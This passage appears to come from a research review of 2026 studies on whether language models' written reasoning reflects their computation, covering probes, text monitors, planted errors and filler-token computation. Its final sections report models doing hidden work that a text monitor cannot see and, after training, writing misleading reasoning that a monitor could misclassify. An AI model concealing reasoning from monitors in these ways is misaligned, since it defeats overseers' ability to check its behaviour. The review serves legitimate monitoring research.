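The hint may still have been present in between, because a classifier that reads one token can miss information held at others, as single-token probes did with R1. The hint was also easy to recover from responses that didn't follow it, so the final rise reflects more than the answer showing up in the hidden state. For the same reason, finding the hint near the end of a trace doesn't show that it decided the answer.

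Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured what a hint does to the reasoning without using hidden states. They estimated the advantage of each reasoning step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the chance that the model will reach the trace's final answer if it continues from the text so far, s. Q(s, a) is the same chance after step a is added. The estimates of these chances come from 50 continuations at each step, and a step counts as consequential if it clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

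In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the narrators of 100 personal anecdotes were in the wrong. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the share of verdicts that agreed with the suggestion rose from 37% to 95%. The suggestion therefore largely determined the verdict before the reasoning began.

This doesn't prove that the reasoning did nothing. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model would have worked out the same thing on almost every attempt.

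### Does a probe find more than the text contains?

A probe can beat a text monitor without finding anything that the text leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their probe on labelled responses from the same model, with the same kinds of questions and hints, whereas the text monitor, GPT-5-nano, had only its instructions. The hidden state at the end of a trace also reflects what the trace says, so the probe may have done better because it was trained to detect information that is also in the text.

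Training can make language models much better at finding the steps that matter in a written solution. Du and colleagues asked models to find the consequential steps in mathematics solutions that Qwen3-1.7B had written with its reasoning mode off. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so random guessing would score about 0.02 on their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Noise in the labels limits even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best untrained judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of that limit. After training on labelled steps, the judges reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong final answers, and a trained judge with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion.

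The trained judges reached only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with correct answers. Some of their success on solutions with wrong answers may come from an easy pattern, because the important step in those is often the one that states the answer. In correct solutions, the wording seems to reveal little about which steps mattered. In one trace, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake. The earlier one left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the later one, which identified a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues didn't try probes on hidden states, so it is unknown whether probes would identify the important steps any better.

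The same question arises about VERITAS, a method for detecting unfaithful traces introduced in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). VERITAS translates hidden states into words with a variant of the logit lens. Before applying the output layer, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that estimates how a change at the hidden state's layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones.

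Wang and colleagues divided each trace into five parts and looked for words that distinguished the hidden states of faithful traces from those of unfaithful ones. On one benchmark, words such as "provided", "statement" and "assess" matched the faithful traces more closely. A linear classifier then used the strength and location of these matches, and how they changed across layers and parts of the trace.

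They also compared this internal trajectory with one built from word frequencies in each part of the text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two trajectories were more similar in faithful traces, especially near the end. Word frequencies are a crude summary of what a text means, so the comparison only roughly shows how well the text and the internal state agree.

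The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, over five datasets. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | With Qwen3-4B | With Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Probe at the end of the trace | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| Untrained language model reading the text | 57.5% | 50.2% |

Most of the traces came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to Qwen and Llama and recorded the two models' hidden states. Those states can't contain any information about how Gemini computed its answer beyond what Gemini wrote. The labels also rest largely on the text. In one benchmark, a trace that followed a hint counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and in the other, expert annotators judged each trace. VERITAS's lead over the text judges, which had only 7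 or 8 billion parameters, therefore shows that a trained detector can beat untrained judges, but it doesn't show that VERITAS detects hidden reasons.

A suitable control would train two probes of the same kind with the same traces and labels, one on the hidden states of the model that generated the traces and the other on those of a similar model given the traces as input. If both probes did equally well, the text would be enough for the prediction. If the first probe did better, the generating model's hidden states would contain information about that model that the second model couldn't easily recover from the text. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a useful further comparison. For probes that run before the reasoning, the control would have to use the prompt alone, because the prompt already shows how hard the question is and which option the hint points to.

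Without such a control, it is unclear how much of Mirtaheri and Belkin's result comes from information missing from the text. The same doubt applies to the probes that detected some harmful responses after safe-looking traces. The doubt is less serious for R1's early answers on factual questions, because forced answering, which needs no trained probe, also detected them before the text monitor did.

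### Answers computed as the model writes

A trace that omits one influence may still contain the steps that produce the answer. In the arithmetic problems that Kudo and colleagues studied, for example, the answer depended on the equations in the trace. In all nine models they tested, the values that the model had to calculate became reliably readable only after the trace had begun. This was also true for Qwen2.5-7B on problems with an extra step.

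Qwen2.5-7B also seemed to compute only the values it needed. The best probe recovered the values needed for the answer every time, but when a problem included an irrelevant equation such as C = 4 + 5, it recovered C at most 44% of the time. The calculations reflected in the hidden states thus matched those in the text.

Other researchers had predicted models' final answers from hidden states before the models wrote any reasoning, which seems to contradict this. Kudo and colleagues point out that models could often answer those questions, such as ones about sport, from memory. The early predictions were poor on a logical deduction task in the same earlier work. R1's traces show a similar difference between factual questions and graduate-level science.

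The experiment tested a narrow case. Worked examples in the prompt set the form of the trace, so the models had little chance to solve the problems another way. The problems also contained no hint or other influence that a trace could leave out.

### Planting an error in the reasoning

If a model uses its written steps, an error in one of them should affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on correct solutions with at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the original tests, they changed a number or an operation in solutions to GSM8K problems and inserted false statements in solutions to other problems, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to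 a wrong answer.

The table gives each model's normal accuracy and the share of planted errors it followed. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy, errors followed | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy, errors followed | R1-distilled Qwen-7B: accuracy, errors followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
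| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed more of the planted errors on the tasks they found harder. On GSM8K, Gemma silently ignored 94.5% of the errors. The R1-distilled model followed few errors on any task, which Jia and Mu attribute to a habit of checking that it acquired in training. However, they planted this model's errors in the steps after its reasoning trace, so if the trace stayed in the context, the model could look up the right result there.

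GSM8K was the easiest dataset and the only one with altered numbers, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations on Gemma. The model followed 64.5% of altered numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. False statements on GSM8K misled it only 6.5% of the time. A regression over all the results attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

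That split understates how much the type of error mattered. On the hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of false statements. The regression also measures difficulty only by ranking four groups of tasks, which differ in other ways. The 29 MMLU subjects are better evidence because they share one format. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in a subject called global facts. The 44% rate for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high, because two people checked a random sample by hand and found a rate of 24%. That was still above the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

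Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written reasoning as a task approaches the limit of the model's ability. But a confident false statement in a factual question works much like a hint. A model that can't answer the question may adopt the statement, which shows that the model is easily swayed but not that its own reasoning normally decides its answers. A model that ignores an error may still need its written reasoning. It could take the right number from the problem and go on to write steps that its answer depends on. Jia and Mu acknowledge that written reasoning may accurately describe a model's computation even when the model could answer without it.

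Du and colleagues found a similar pattern without planting errors. Nearly all solutions to AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, compared with a smaller share of solutions to the easier GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. The model wrote all the steps itself, so persuasion can't explain this result. Together, the two results are good evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem is hard for them.

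Jia and Mu also trained linear probes on Gemma's hidden states around the planted error. The best AUROC was 85% for predicting that the model would ignore the error and 78% for predicting that it would follow it. One probe was 99.9% accurate on their first labels, which came largely from keywords, but the same design was only 75.0% accurate on labels from a language model. The keyword labels had depended partly on the type of error, which the probe could detect. Steering along one probe direction didn't change how the model responded to errors. Steering along eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

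### The influence of later steps

Errors planted later in a solution had less effect. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through, 27.4% of those halfway and 22.5% of those at three quarters. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this decline with a finer measure, based on the model's confidence in the correct answer. They calculated the margin

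m = (score of the correct answer − highest score of any other token) / S,

where S adjusts for the typical spread of a model's scores. They then corrupted one step, deleted all the later ones, and calculated the loss

100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|.

A loss of 0 means the change had no effect, and 100 means the margin disappeared. A negative loss means the model became more confident in the correct answer.

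On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. The models differed far more on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, where the losses were 84, 21 and −52. Gemma solved 99% of these puzzles but was more confident when its reasoning was corrupted and cut short. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma already has the answer and that the written steps distract it. A corrupted step containing "no" might also push the model towards answering "false", which is sometimes correct.

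Ye and colleagues report that the loss peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and that later steps contribute little. They call this point the reasoning horizon and suggest that developers could cut the text after it. But by the paper's step counts, only three of the nine peaks are in that range. The other six are between 63% and 100%, and for two models on PrOntoQA, the peak is at the last step.

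The design also doesn't show why a loss is small. The model may not use the corrupted step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they could avoid by corrupting a step and keeping the later ones. The second explanation would fit the finding that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends, but none of the three models here is a reasoning model. Each task also had only 100 problems.

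### Computation that leaves no mark in the text

All these tests examine or alter written steps, but a model can also do useful work that no written step describes, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) showed in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models artificial tasks to answer without written reasoning. Many of the models became more accurate when the same meaningless sequence was placed before every answer. Without special training, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. A monitor couldn't learn anything about the calculation by reading the sequence.

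A model could also use the extra computation for something other than the main task. In one test, Opus 4.5 had to check a simple hidden condition while multiplying. With the meaningless sequence, it recognised 44.5% of the cases that met the condition, compared with 33.5% without it, and its multiplication didn't get worse. The sequence didn't clearly improve its recognition of two harder conditions.

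These gains varied with the model, task and sequence, and were small compared with those from written reasoning. Some may not reflect work on the question. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the sequence couldn't attend to the question, so the sequence must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. On a different task, linear probes recovered the correct answer more accurately from the hidden states over a helpful sequence than they could without the sequence. A monitor with access to hidden states might therefore detect work on the question during such a sequence.

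Baherwani and colleagues found little sign of hidden computation in meaningful reasoning. They gave Qwen3-235B two questions at once and checked whether it secretly worked on one while writing out its reasoning about the other. It never did, even after training that rewarded doing so. In one version, they could replace the reasoning about the first question with a single random token without lowering accuracy on the second.

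A weaker form of concealment did appear when the model worked on one question at a time. After training, it sometimes stated the correct answer, wrote "wait" or "however", and continued with false reasoning that it then ignored in its final answer. A text monitor could easily misclassify this as a real change of mind.
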